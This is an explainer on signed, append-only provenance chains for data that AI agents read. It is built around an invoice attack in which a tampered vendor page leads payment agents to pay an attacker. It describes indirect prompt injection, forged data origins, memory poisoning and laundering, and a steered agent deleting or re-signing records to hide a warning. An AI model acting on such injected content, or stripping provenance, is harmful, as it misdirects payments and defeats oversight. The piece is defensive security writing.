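# Append-only provenance chains for data that AI agents consume

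## What is a provenance chain, and why would an AI agent need one?

A provenance chain is a series of signed records about one piece of data. Each record names a party that captured, changed or passed on the data and refers to the records it builds on, so a reader can trace the data from its present form back to where it entered the chain. The chain may travel with the data or be kept in a separate log. It is append-only, which means that parties add new records at the end and that changing an earlier record breaks the links after it.

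The idea is older than AI agents. Alam and Wang (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement*, describe data provenance as the complete history of operations on data, which investigators use to reconstruct an attack on a computer system. The history forms a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows never loop back, because one file or report often has several inputs. PROV-DM, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard model for such graphs, covers things, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or programs responsible, but it doesn't protect the history from forgery. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for evidence about what agents did, finds the same gap in common data-engineering tools, which rely on whoever keeps the catalogue to be honest.

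Signatures and hashes are meant to close that gap, and governments have begun to recommend them. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners on securing the data used to train and operate AI systems. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the recommendations include cryptographically signed, append-only ledgers.

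### An invoice and five programs

Suppose a company lets software pay its bills. A gateway G fetches a vendor's invoice page from the web, and a service E extracts the text. A research agent A summarises the text, and an assistant agent C reads the summary and asks a payments agent B to pay. An attacker has got into the vendor's website and replaced the bank account number on the invoice, so B pays the attacker.

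A, B and C are AI agents, which are programs that carry out actions chosen by a large language model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. The agent starts with its developer's system prompt and appends the user's request. It sends this text, called the context, to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a web page. If the model returns a tool call, the agent runs the tool, appends the result to the context and calls the model again.

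Many other things end up in the context. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) lists stored memories, files, configuration, clipboard contents, contact entries, tool descriptions, earlier conversation turns and summaries of those turns. Messages from other agents also enter the context, and the model receives all of this as one run of text.

David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model does not separate commands from data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything so far, whereas a database can keep commands and data strictly apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a form runs as a command.

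Developers tag text to identify its role as system, user or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models distinguish roles by these tags. They trained classifiers on models' internal states, using identical neutral text under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When they tagged every word of a conversation as the user's, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as 85% reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

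In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could still read a passage's role from the model's internals after the content and format had changed, but that role did not determine what the model did next. A program that must decide about a payment still can't get a dependable label from the model.

A better model would fix only part of this, because the text often doesn't show where it came from. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials" while analysing documents. The same words could be a legitimate step from the company's own software or a line that an attacker planted in a document. (Rajagopalan works for a security company whose platform the paper extends, but the point doesn't depend on the product.) Even more clearly,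 no person or machine can tell who typed a bank account number from its digits.

### Injected instructions, false data and poisoned memory

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, steer an agent even though their author has no authority over it. The agent fetches the text itself while working for an honest user, so the attacker never communicates with it directly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch.

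Criminals already try it on payments. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Infosecurity Magazine, October 2026) covers a case similar to the invoice above. Barracuda, another security company, described an invoice email with hidden text telling the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed the vendor's payment details.

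Filtering out anything that looks like a command is a poor remedy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a command in external data is not by itself an attack. For example, a user may ask an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page. Whether the command is legitimate depends on what the user authorised, which a filter can't determine from the wording alone.

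The invoice case also contains no command. The agents pay the invoice as the user wants, and only a number is wrong. Choi and colleagues study a related attack, in which the attacker disguises malicious data as data the agent trusts. In one example, a comment on the code-hosting site GitHub carries a forged author field, so a coding agent mistakes a stranger for the project's maintainer. Against strong agent defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and injected data up to 50%. This attack forges the text's origin. An attacker could also write a line such as "source: finance department" into the context, so provenance has to be stored outside it, where ordinary code can check it. The invoice case is harder because the page's content is false even though its origin is correct.

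Memory poisoning is an attack that plants false or malicious content in an agent's long-term memory, so that the agent later retrieves it as its own knowledge. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that this takes one successful write, whereas prompt injection requires the hostile text to be in the model's input each time. The paper's attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that memories planted in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could influence answers after the original content was gone.

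Dash and colleagues identify compaction as one route. In compaction, an agent condenses a long session into notes and typically treats every source in it alike. Suppose A does this with the invoice. Next month, A retrieves the false account number from its memory, with no web page involved, and if A signs its notes, the number carries A's signature. This is laundering, in which untrusted content passes through a trusted party and then appears to be that party's own.

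### Hashes, signatures, registries and pointers

A cryptographic hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. If one digit of the account number changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A receiver that has a trustworthy hash can therefore check whether the bytes it received are the original ones. However, the hash does not show who computed it. An attacker who alters a file can compute a new hash for it, so an unsigned hash that arrives by the same route as the file protects against little more than accidental changes.

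A digital signature ties the bytes to a private key that the signer keeps secret. Only that key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the bytes are true or harmless. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) describe a design in which a trusted program beside the agent signs a hash of each output. They point out that if an attacker has steered the agent, the signed record is still accurate, but it records what the attacker wanted.

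A public key is only a number, so B needs some way to know that a given key belongs to A. A public-key registry is a list that links keys to names, comparable to the list of certificate authorities a web browser accepts. The registry is only as reliable as its admission rules. Liu and Yu note that if anyone can enrol, an impostor becomes indistinguishable from a legitimate operator. Being listed also doesn't guarantee that an operator will behave well. Finally, somebody has to remove stolen keys. Liu and Yu's prototype can revoke a key on one verifier but has no durable way to spread the revocation to others.

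A hash pointer is the hash of an earlier record, stored inside a later one. In Liu and Yu's simplest design it is

$$\text{prev\_hash} = \text{SHA256}(\text{canonical\_json}(\text{parent}))$$

where the inner function writes the parent record out in one fixed way, with sorted fields and no stray spaces, because the same record in a different layout would have a different hash. The signature on the later record covers the pointer. If anybody then edits the parent, its hash changes and the pointer no longer matches. A pointer does not show consent, though. Liu and Yu observe that a signer can point to any record it can see, whether or not that record's signer had anything to do with it. Pointers also run backwards only, so an earlier record gives no hint of whether later ones exist.

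### The invoice with records attached

With these tools the company can attach a record to each step before B.

| Record | Signer | Step | Points to | What the valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Gateway G | Fetches the invoice page | Nothing earlier (root record) | G vouches that it received these bytes from this address |
| R1 | Service E | Extracts the text | R0 | E released this text and gave R0 as its source |
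| R2 | Agent A | Summarises the text | R1 | A released this summary and gave R1 as its source |
| R3 | Agent C | Asks B to pay | R2 | C made this request and gave R2 as its source |

The payment is wrong even though all four signatures are valid and all three pointers match. None of the signatures is the vendor's, and R0 accurately records a page that was already false when G fetched it.

The benefit to B is narrower but still useful. With a sender-only check, B verifies C's signature and learns that C asked for a payment. With lineage verification, which covers every record back to an accepted root, B also learns that the account number came from a public web page and a model's summary of it, not from the finance department's vendor file. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and vendor changes, and a company could require that for every payment without a chain. With a chain,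 B's code can hold only the payments whose details came from doubtful sources for approval and let the others through.

### Credentials and action logs

An access credential may also carry a signature, but it establishes what its holder may do. C might hold one that lets it request payments up to a certain sum. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes credentials, which concern what an entity is authorised to do, from provenance, which concerns where something came from. Liu and Yu add that a credential records a permission at the time of issue and need not describe the bytes its holder later releases. In the invoice case, C has valid credentials to request the payment and B has valid credentials to make it, and the attacker exploits both permissions without holding either. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting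 for them. David C argues that language models are inherently confusable in this way.

An audit log of actions is easier to mistake for a provenance chain, because both can use the same cryptography. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, keeps an audit log in which each record contains the hash of the one before, so an edit to any entry breaks every later link. Such a log records what an agent did over time, whereas a provenance chain records which parties handled a piece of data. Even an accurate, unaltered log of B's actions could show that B received a request from C at 10:04 and paid at 10:05, yet contain nothing about a web page. Both kinds of record can be stored together. *NovaFabric* seals evidence of an agent's run and also records which outputs derive from which inputs, so an investigator can query both. Liu and Yu's chains instead record which operator delegated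 work to which, mainly to assign responsibility after an incident.

### What "cannot be stripped" can mean

Cryptography cannot stop C from copying the summary out of its signed wrapper and sending B the bare text. C can also discard R0, R1 and R2 and sign the text as if it had originated with C, which is called re-origination. The signature on that new record would be valid.

So "cannot be stripped" describes the receiver's policy as much as the data. If B accepts payment details without records, an attacker can strip the records without B noticing. If B requires all payment details to have an unbroken chain back to a root it accepts for that purpose, it will reject bare text. It will also reject text re-originated by C, provided it does not accept C as a root for bank details. A transparency log, an append-only list that several parties can inspect, may give B a second place to look for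 the missing records. B's code has to enforce the requirement on every request, because an attacker would exploit an exception for urgent invoices.

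## How is an append-only chain built, record by record?

Each of the records R0 to R3 must contain enough information for B to check it without trusting whoever delivered it. The format below follows the signed record in Liu and Yu's prototype and adds a field for the operation, because the invoice chain describes changes to data.

### What each field is for

The content hash ties a record to particular bytes. Without it, an attacker could take four genuine records from last month's invoice and attach them to this month's false one, and all four signatures would still be valid.

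A record also names its signer and the key for checking the signature. B could check the signature without the name by trying every key in its registry, but it needs the name to apply the company's rules, which may accept G but not C as the start of a chain. Liu and Yu's verifier looks up the named operator and checks that the key identifier matches the registered key.

The operation field records what the signer did, such as "fetch", "extract" or "summarise". If R2 lacked it, B would know that A had released some text and had given R1 as its source, but not whether A had copied the account number or rewritten the whole passage. Ordinary code can check a copy, but not a summary, by comparing it with the original.

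Parent hashes are the hash pointers that link the records. Without them, an attacker could remove R1 and present R2 as if it followed R0, and every remaining signature would still verify.

A creation time and an expiry time stop people from presenting an old record as current, such as a record of an invoice page that the vendor has since corrected. The signer takes the time from its own clock, so a dishonest signer can write a false time. The parent hashes give some independent evidence of order, because A cannot include the hash of R1 before R1 exists, but they don't show when each record was created.

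A nonce is a random number that a signer uses only once, and Liu and Yu's has 128 bits. If C sends B a genuine payment request and an attacker resends an exact copy, every hash and signature in the copy is still valid, so B can refuse it only if B has kept a list of the nonces it has accepted. The expiry time limits how long B must keep each nonce. A second payments agent with its own list would still accept the copy, and Liu and Yu's prototype has no list shared between verifiers. In a data chain, B should apply the one-use rule only to the payment request, because R0 may legitimately be an ancestor of several requests.

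A record's declared depth is the number of records from the root to that record. A verifier that only compares neighbouring records would accept R1, R2 and R3 with R0 missing, since the pointers between them still match. But if R3 has a signed depth of four and B receives only three records, B can reject them.

Finally, the signature has to cover all of these fields. If it left out the expiry time, anyone carrying the record could set a later one. In Liu and Yu's design, the trusted program beside the agent also fills in these fields, so an attacker who has steered the model can't make it write its own parent hashes. Their design also includes a signed label for the stretch of output that a record covers, such as one tool call or one conversation turn. But the prototype has no sequence numbers to accompany the label, so it can't detect when someone reorders the parts of a session.

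### One record, one sequence of bytes

A signature covers bytes, but programs hold a record in memory as a set of fields. A must write the fields out as bytes before signing, and B must reproduce exactly those bytes before checking the signature. JSON, a common text format for named fields, lets two programs write the same record as different bytes. They can order the fields differently, put different spaces between them, or write the same amount as 1200 and 1200.0.

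Canonical encoding removes these choices. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines one such encoding for JSON. The data can still be sent in its original layout, because the sender and receiver both convert it before hashing. The documentation of VertRule, a small software library, lists the rules that matter most for compatibility: programs sort field names by their UTF-16 codes (a standard numbering of characters), write numbers and text as JavaScript does, omit unnecessary spaces, and reject records with a repeated field name.

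Besides sorting the fields, the signer and verifier must encode characters the same way. Liu and Yu's prototype sorts the fields, but its Python JSON writer replaces every character outside basic English text with a code. If the vendor's name is Müller, the prototype writes the second letter as the six characters `\u00fc`, whereas JCS keeps the letter. A verifier that follows JCS would reject this record even if nobody had changed it. Liu and Yu state that their encoding is not a full JCS implementation. This does no harm as long as the same code signs and checks the records. The Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)*, a chapter of a software manual, describes signatures made in Python that fail against bytes from a Go program. It also mentions a public test suite with roughly 286,000 cases for catching such differences.

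These mismatches make B reject good records, which is annoying but safe. The opposite failure, in which two programs read the same bytes differently, is worse. Suppose a payment request contains the field "account" twice, first with the vendor's number and then with the attacker's. Some JSON readers keep the first value and others keep the last. If B's verifier keeps the first and its payment code keeps the last, B approves the vendor's account but pays the attacker's, even though the signature is valid. The IETF (2019) draft of JCS already ruled out repeated names in input data. B's payment code should also use the fields that the verifier parsed instead of parsing the message again.

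CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, needs similar rules. Its deterministic form uses the shortest encoding of every integer, gives the length of each list and text string in advance, and sorts field names by their encoded bytes. An older rule set, usually called canonical CBOR, puts shorter names first. The two rule sets can order the same record's fields differently, so a chain format has to state which one it uses.

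### From R0 to R3

Let $x_i$ be the bytes that a party releases at step $i$, and let Canon be the agreed encoding. The body of a record, $b_i$, contains the content hash, signer, operation, parent hash, time, nonce and depth. For the invoice, the four bodies are

$$
\begin{aligned}
b_0 &= (H(x_0),\ G,\ \text{fetch},\ \text{none},\ t_0,\ n_0,\ 1)\\
b_1 &= (H(x_1),\ E,\ \text{extract},\ h_0,\ t_1,\ n_1,\ 2)\\
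b_2 &= (H(x_2),\ A,\ \text{summarise},\ h_1,\ t_2,\ n_2,\ 3)\\
b_3 &= (H(x_3),\ C,\ \text{request payment},\ h_2,\ t_3,\ n_3,\ 4)
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_0$ is the page, $x_1$ the text, $x_2$ the summary and $x_3$ the request. Each party signs its body with its private key $k_i$, attaches the signature, and hashes the result:

$$
\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}(\mathrm{Canon}(b_i)), \qquad \text{record}_i = (b_i, \sigma_i), \qquad h_i = H(\mathrm{Canon}(\text{record}_i)).
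$$

Each $\text{record}_i$ contains $h_{i-1}$, the hash of the previous record, which in turn contains $h_{i-2}$, so $h_3$ depends on every byte of all four records. Adding a record doesn't require the whole history, however. For example, A needs only R1 to make R2.

B checks the chain from the newest record backwards. It hashes the request it received and compares the result with the content hash in R3. It then verifies C's signature, hashes R2, and compares the result with the parent hash in R3. B repeats this until it reaches R0, which has no parent, where it checks that the company accepts G as a starting point. B doesn't need the invoice page for these checks, because the records contain only its hash. If B later wants to compare the account number with the page, anyone can supply a copy, and B can use the hash in R0 to check whether it is the page G fetched.

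Now suppose somebody changes R1. An outsider fails at once, because E's signature no longer matches the changed fields. E itself is a more interesting case. Perhaps E made an extraction error and its operator wants to hide it after the payment has gone wrong. E has its own key, so it can sign a new version, R1′, without any forgery. But

$$
H(\mathrm{Canon}(\text{record}_1')) \neq h_1,
$$

and R2 still contains $h_1$. To repair the link, E would need a new R2 with the new hash in it. That changes the bytes under A's signature, so A would have to sign again. The hash of R2 would then change as well, and C would have to sign R3 again.

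A record is protected by the parties that build on it. Nobody has built on R3 yet, and C could sign a different R3 with the same parent. The chain alone would not reveal the earlier version, although B could if it had kept its copy. The term "append-only" is therefore more accurate for records with an honest successor than for the newest record.

### The chain of Hasan, Sion and Winslett

Researchers worked out most of this for ordinary documents. According to Alam and Wang, the earliest provenance systems assumed a benign environment. Hasan, Sion and Winslett (2009), in *The Case of the Fake Picasso*, assumed instead that the people who handle a document may want to falsify its history. In their model, each user fully controls their own machine, and the document moves between machines with its chain attached. In one of their examples, a doctor misreads a patient's test results, the patient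 sues two other doctors who relied on them, and an expert witness must determine from the medical record who made the mistake. The first doctor must not be able to change the old diagnosis, and the other two must not be able to frame an innocent colleague.

The design does not defend against an attacker who removes the whole chain. It also does not track who reads a document, because a spy can memorise a page and retype it elsewhere. In many trades neither gap matters much. A cow with no history is suspicious, and a pharmacy refuses drugs without a record of the middlemen. A farmer is instead tempted to delete the one entry showing a sick cow on his feed lot.

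A record in their design is

$$
P_i = U_i,\ W_i,\ \mathrm{hash}(D_i),\ C_i,\ \text{public}_i,\ I_i
$$

with the user's identity $U_i$, a description of the changes $W_i$ (which may be encrypted), the hash of the changed document, an optional certificate for the user's public key, and material for decrypting the hidden fields. The remaining field, $C_i$, holds the chain together:

$$
C_i = S_{U_i}\big(\mathrm{hash}(U_i, W_i, \mathrm{hash}(D_i), \text{public}_i, I_i)\ |\ C_{i-1}\big),
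$$

where $S_{U_i}$ is the user's signature and the vertical bar joins two values. Each user signs the previous user's signature along with their own entry. The chain for the invoice uses a hash of the whole parent record for the same purpose.

Hasan and colleagues promise that an auditor will detect a single attacker who adds or removes other people's entries at the start or in the middle of the chain, or a chain that somebody has moved to a different document. They also promise that signers cannot deny their own entries. Two colluding users cannot forge an innocent person's entry between their own. They also cannot remove real entries between their own once a later, honest user has signed, because any change there makes that user's signature fail.

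In a chain of users A to F, a malicious last user, F, can remove E with D's help and present A, B, C, D, F as the full history. According to the paper, technical means alone can't prevent this, since D could always have handed the document to F directly.

If the changes are reversible, an auditor can start from the current document, undo $W_n$ to recover the previous version, compare that version's hash with the one in the previous record, and repeat until the document is empty. An unrecorded change shows up as a mismatch. This works well for edits to a file, but B can't reverse A's summary because it leaves out most of the invoice text.

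The design also lets users hide parts of a record without breaking the chain. Before signing, a user replaces a sensitive entry $s$ with a commitment, $\mathrm{hash}(s, r)$, where $r$ is a large random number. A laboratory that sends a DNA sample elsewhere for a second opinion can then leave out $s$ and $r$ so that its earlier findings don't bias the new tests, and the second laboratory can still verify every signature. The random number is necessary because an entry such as a test name or a bank account number has so few possible values that somebody could otherwise hash them all and find the match.

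### When a record has several parents

Suppose A's summary draws on both the invoice text and a purchase order from the company's own purchasing system, which has a root record Q. R2 then contains two parent hashes, $h_1$ and $h_Q$, and the records form a graph instead of a line. The graph can't contain a loop, because a record has to exist before another record can include its hash.

Zhang, Chapman and LeFevre, in *Do You Know Where Your Data’s Been?*, extended the 2009 design to such cases. They had databases in mind, for example a drug company that combines patients' ages from one doctor with blood counts from a laboratory and sends the result to a regulator. When participant $p$ combines objects $A_1$ to $A_n$, with values $v_1$ to $v_n$, into a new object $B$ with value $v$, the signature is

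$$
C = S_p\Big(h\big(h(A_1,v_1)|\cdots|h(A_n,v_n)\big)\ \Big|\ h(B,v)\ \Big|\ C_1|\cdots|C_n\Big).
$$

The new record's signature covers the inputs, the output, and the latest signature in each input's history. Programs must all sort the inputs in the same order, or two correct programs would compute different values for the same record. The new record's sequence number is one more than the highest among its inputs.

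In the paper's worked example, a participant combines the first version of object A with a later version of B to make C. Another participant then combines C with A's third version to make D. D therefore includes two versions of A, one through C and one directly, and its signature covers both routes. In such a graph, the number of records no longer matches the depth. Liu and Yu's depth check works because their verifier receives a single path from root to leaf. With merged inputs, a verifier has to follow every parent hash and find a record for each.

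Zhang and colleagues also chose a separate chain for each object rather than one chain for the whole database. With a single chain, two people working on unrelated objects would have to wait for each other so that the entries stayed in order, and one corrupted entry could make everything after it impossible to check.

If R2 is a merged record, with both the web page and the purchase order as parents, B can't tell which of them the account number came from. Zhang and colleagues give tables, rows and single cells their own histories and hash them as a tree, so that each item's hash covers the hashes of its parts. The invoice chain could likewise give the account number its own record with only one parent, provided that ordinary code copies the number and the model doesn't retype it.

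### Consent from the earlier party

In all of these designs, the later party alone decides which parent to name. Rangwala (2014), in *Secure Digital Provenance*, objected that this leaves the newest records weakly tied to the rest. An insider can keep the first part of a chain, drop the remainder and sign a new ending. In Rangwala's scheme, when a document changes hands, both users sign the document's hash, a list of the public keys of everyone so far, including the recipient, and the sender's own record signature. Each user's signature goes into the other's record. A record can have several such signatures when documents merge or split. However, Rangwala assumes that nobody steals a key and that neighbours in the chain don't collude.

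Liu and Yu drop the assumption about keys and compare three ways to link records between "deployers", the services that host agents and hold their signing keys. The parent deployer delegates a task to the child, but the mathematics is the same when the parent supplies data and the child derives something from it.

Their signed linked list is the construction used for the invoice above. In the Merkle variant, the child signs the top value of a tree of hashes over all the records so far, which can shorten the proof that one selected ancestor belongs to the chain. For a verifier that reads the whole path, this adds a consistency check but no new signer. In the co-signed graph, the parent has to sign the link as well. Both sign

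$$
\tau = \mathrm{Canon}\big(\text{domain},\ \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{Canon}(v_A)),\ \bar{v}_B\big),
$$

where $v_A$ is the parent's record and $\bar{v}_B$ is the child's record with the list of signatures left blank, since a signature can't cover itself. The domain is a fixed label that stops anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. The child then signs the completed record. Links within one deployer need only that deployer's signature.

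Liu and Yu's co-signed graph goes further than Rangwala's handover, in which the sender approves the document that the recipient gets. In Liu and Yu's design, the parent approves the particular record that the child makes, including the hash of its output. A thief with the child's key could reuse a Rangwala-style handover for a different output, but in the co-signed graph the thief would need a new signature from the parent.

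While all keys are secret, the three designs perform alike. Liu and Yu compared them with three weaker formats:

| Attack | No links | Unsigned parent hashes | Signed records without links | The three signed designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a stray record | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Remove a middle record and join the ends | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Move a record into another chain | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
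| Revise a record that has children | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Add extra children to a valid parent | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected only with a signed limit and a counter |

Unsigned hashes don't prevent these edits, because the attacker can recompute them. In the three signed designs, every such edit either breaks a parent commitment or requires a signature the attacker can't produce. But the verifier has to count children to detect extra ones, because each is valid on its own.

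Liu and Yu ran 27,000 altered chains through their verifier, and it accepted none. They treat this as evidence about their code, not about the strength of the cryptography, because under the assumptions about keys and hashes, an altered chain could pass only if they had forgotten to program a check.

### When an attacker steals a key

The original invoice attack needed no stolen key, but a policy of holding payments whose details came from the web would have stopped it. To get past that policy, an attacker has to make the account number appear to come from a more trusted source.

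Suppose the attacker steals A's key, and the finance department's system F has signed a record V for its vendor file. The attacker writes a summary with the false account number, names V as the parent, and signs as A. Other parties can see V, so the attacker can compute its hash. In the linked list, A's signature is valid, the hash matches, and V is genuine. The Merkle variant fails in the same way, because the attacker can also compute the new top value. B therefore treats the number as coming from the vendor file, although F never gave A anything.

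In the co-signed graph, the attacker also needs F's signature on $\tau$. Liu and Yu state this as a game in which the attacker gets one child's key and may collect signatures on legitimate links from the honest deployers. The attacker wins by producing an accepted link to an honest parent that did not sign it. This happens with probability one against the linked list and the Merkle variant, but with negligible probability against the co-signed graph, where the attacker must forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash.

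| Keys the attacker has | Goal | Linked list and Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | Name an arbitrary parent at another deployer | Accepted | Rejected |
| Parent's | Rewrite the parent record after a child has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One deployer's | Rewrite all of that deployer's records at the end of the chain | Accepted | Accepted |
| Parent's and child's | Invent a link between them | Accepted | Accepted |

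Liu and Yu also tested the false parent claim in a working system, with a parent, a child agent and a tool server running as separate processes on one machine. In 30 tasks for each design, every honest chain verified. The linked list accepted a false claim signed only with the child's key, but the co-signed graph rejected it. On three cloud servers, 1,000 honest co-signed paths verified, and the system rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key. One team ran all of these services, so the tests don't cover the difficulty of getting independent companies to sign for each other.

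That trouble could be considerable, because the parent has to be online whenever a child makes a record across deployers, and the delegation stops if the parent refuses or takes too long. The result also depends on F being selective. If F signs whatever A's key requests, the thief can request a signature, and the theorem doesn't apply because F did sign. To be useful in the invoice case, F should compare the account number in A's summary with the one in the vendor file before signing. F needs the summary itself to do this, since $\tau$ contains only the hash.

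If the attacker has both A's key and F's, all three designs accept the invented link, because both required signatures are valid and nothing in the records distinguishes it from a true one. An honest C further along doesn't help. Its signature would only prevent later changes to the link, whether the link is true or false. Liu and Yu's model does not cover collusion between the two ends.

A company can accidentally create much the same weakness by running E, A and C under one signing key. The links between R1, R2 and R3 then need no outside signature, so a thief with that key can rewrite R2 and R3 in any of the three designs.

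## Which links can be removed, and what makes the removal visible?

An attacker needs a stolen key to forge a link, but anyone who handles the invoice data can delete records without one. C receives the summary with R0, R1 and R2 attached and chooses what to send on. An intruder on the network between C and B can also drop records. B then has to judge from the records it receives whether others are missing.

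The table lists the possible cuts. Its third column applies when every record has a signature, a content hash and a signed parent hash, and B checks the records it receives only against each other.

| Cut | What B receives | Result with parent hashes alone | What exposes the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard everything | The bare request | Nothing to check | A rule that payment details need a chain |
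| Drop the newest record | The summary with R0, R1 and R2 | Valid | A signed recipient in each record |
| Drop the newest records and continue | C's request with R0, R1 and a new record from C | Valid | A signed recipient, or a chain that C can't extend from an earlier point |
| Drop the oldest record | The request with R1, R2 and R3 | Valid, although R1 points to a missing record | Signed depth, or a search for an accepted root |
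| Remove a middle record | The request with R0, R2 and R3 | Invalid | The parent hash in R2 |
| Splice in another chain | The request with R3 placed after the finance department's record V | Invalid, unless C signs a new record that names V | The parent hash in R3, or a missing co-signature from finance |
| Re-originate | C's request with a single new root record from C | Valid | A list of accepted roots |

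Parent hashes are enough to detect the removal of records from the middle of the chain. A missing R0 is also easy to detect if B looks for it, because R1 contains a hash that matches nothing B has received.

A parent that A never lists is harder to notice. If A draws on both the web page and a purchase order, it could name only the purchase order when it signs R2. The chain then contains no hash of the page's record, so B has no gap to find.

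### Why a shortened chain still verifies

Parent hashes point only backwards, so nothing in R2 depends on R3. If somebody deletes R3, the parent hashes in R1 and R2 still match and the three remaining signatures are still valid. Signed depth doesn't reveal the deletion either, because R2 has a depth of three and B has received three records. It can show that records are missing from the beginning of a chain but not from the end, although Liu and Yu list truncation among the attacks it stops.

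The content hash limits the damage. The hash in R2 matches the summary, not the payment request, so an attacker who drops R3 has to deliver the summary. B was expecting a request and may ignore the summary.

The attack is more useful when the last recorded operation left the data unchanged. Suppose the company adds a scanner S between A and C. S compares the account number with the finance department's vendor file, finds a mismatch, and signs a record with the operation "flag" and the same content hash as R2. If an attacker has steered C, C can delete that record and sign a new R3 with R2 as its parent and a depth of four. B then sees no flaw in the chain.

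A company like B should therefore require a record that S checked the account number and found a match, rather than rely on warnings in such a chain. An attacker can delete that record too, but then B refuses to pay.

C can also hide a processing step. If B holds back every payment whose details passed through a language model, C may want to remove A from the history. C has R0 and R1 because they arrived with the summary. It deletes R2 and signs a new record that names R1 as its parent, as if C had worked directly from the extracted text. C chooses the depth written in this record, so it can set it to three.

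### Naming the next recipient

Internet routing has a similar problem. The internet consists of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce the addresses they can reach. Each network that passes on an announcement adds its number to a list that shows the path. Kiltz, Mityagin and colleagues (2005) explain in *Append-Only Signatures* that a dishonest network might shorten the list because its neighbours typically prefer shorter paths and would send it their traffic, which it could then change or drop.

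To make such cuts visible, Lepinski and Sriram (2017), in *BGPsec Protocol Specification*, have each network sign the path so far together with the number of the network that will receive the announcement next. The signature of the $N$th network is

$$
\sigma_N = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_N}\Big(H\big(T_{N+1}\,|\,\sigma_{N-1}\,|\,p_N\,|\cdots|\,\sigma_1\,|\,p_2\,|\,p_1\,|\,m\big)\Big),
$$

where $T_{N+1}$ is the next network's number, $p_i$ is the entry that network $i$ added to the path, and $m$ contains the announced addresses and some technical identifiers. Each earlier signature goes in with an identifier for the key that made it.

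The invoice records could use the same idea by adding a signed field for the next recipient. R0 would name E, R1 would name A, R2 would name C and R3 would name B. B then checks that each record names the signer of the following one and that the last record names B. If C deletes R2 and continues from R1, B sees that E released the text to A, not to C. If someone sends B the summary with only R0 to R2, B rejects it because the last record names C.

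The new field also prevents the replay described in the previous section, where a second payments agent with its own nonce list would accept an exact copy of a request. That agent would now see B's name in R3 and refuse the copy.

However, each party has to know the recipient when it signs. If ten agents read the same web page, G has to make ten records. A file in a shared folder has no known next reader. An agent can address a note in its long-term memory to itself, but somebody else's agent can't use the note without a new record. Named recipients therefore suit messages better than stored data.

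Lepinski and Sriram state that a network that signs a BGPsec announcement confirms only that it received this path and chose to pass it on to the named neighbour. It does not vouch for the earlier signatures. B can't assume that C checked R0 to R2 just because C signed after them.

BGPsec permits one kind of removal. A group of networks can appear to outsiders under a single public number. Before an announcement leaves the group, the last member deletes the other members' entries and signatures and adds one signed entry for the whole group. The shorter path still verifies because the network that sent the announcement into the group addressed it to the public number.

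The company could likewise replace the records from E, A and C with one record of its own when it shows the invoice chain to an outsider, provided that G addressed R0 to the company as a whole. The outsider would then have to trust the company about everything that happened inside it.

Two colluding parties can still defeat the scheme. Lepinski and Sriram give the example of two networks that aren't neighbours. The first signs an announcement for the second and sends it through a private tunnel. The second then passes it on as if it had come over a normal connection. In the invoice case, C could persuade E to sign another copy of R1 that names C, which would remove A from the history. B can't distinguish this from a direct delivery, since E did authorise one.

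BGPsec has a smaller loophole in how it counts path length. It lets some intermediaries, such as the route servers that relay announcements between many networks, declare that they add nothing to the length. Others could misuse this setting to make a path look shorter, and a receiver two or more steps away can't check whether the declaration was legitimate. A company would create the same loophole by exempting "pass-through" services from its depth count.

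### When missing signatures look better than bad ones

When a network sends an announcement to one that doesn't support BGPsec, it converts the announcement to ordinary unsigned BGP, and networks beyond that point lose BGPsec's assurance about the path. Since receivers must still accept unsigned announcements, a missing signature doesn't prove an attack.

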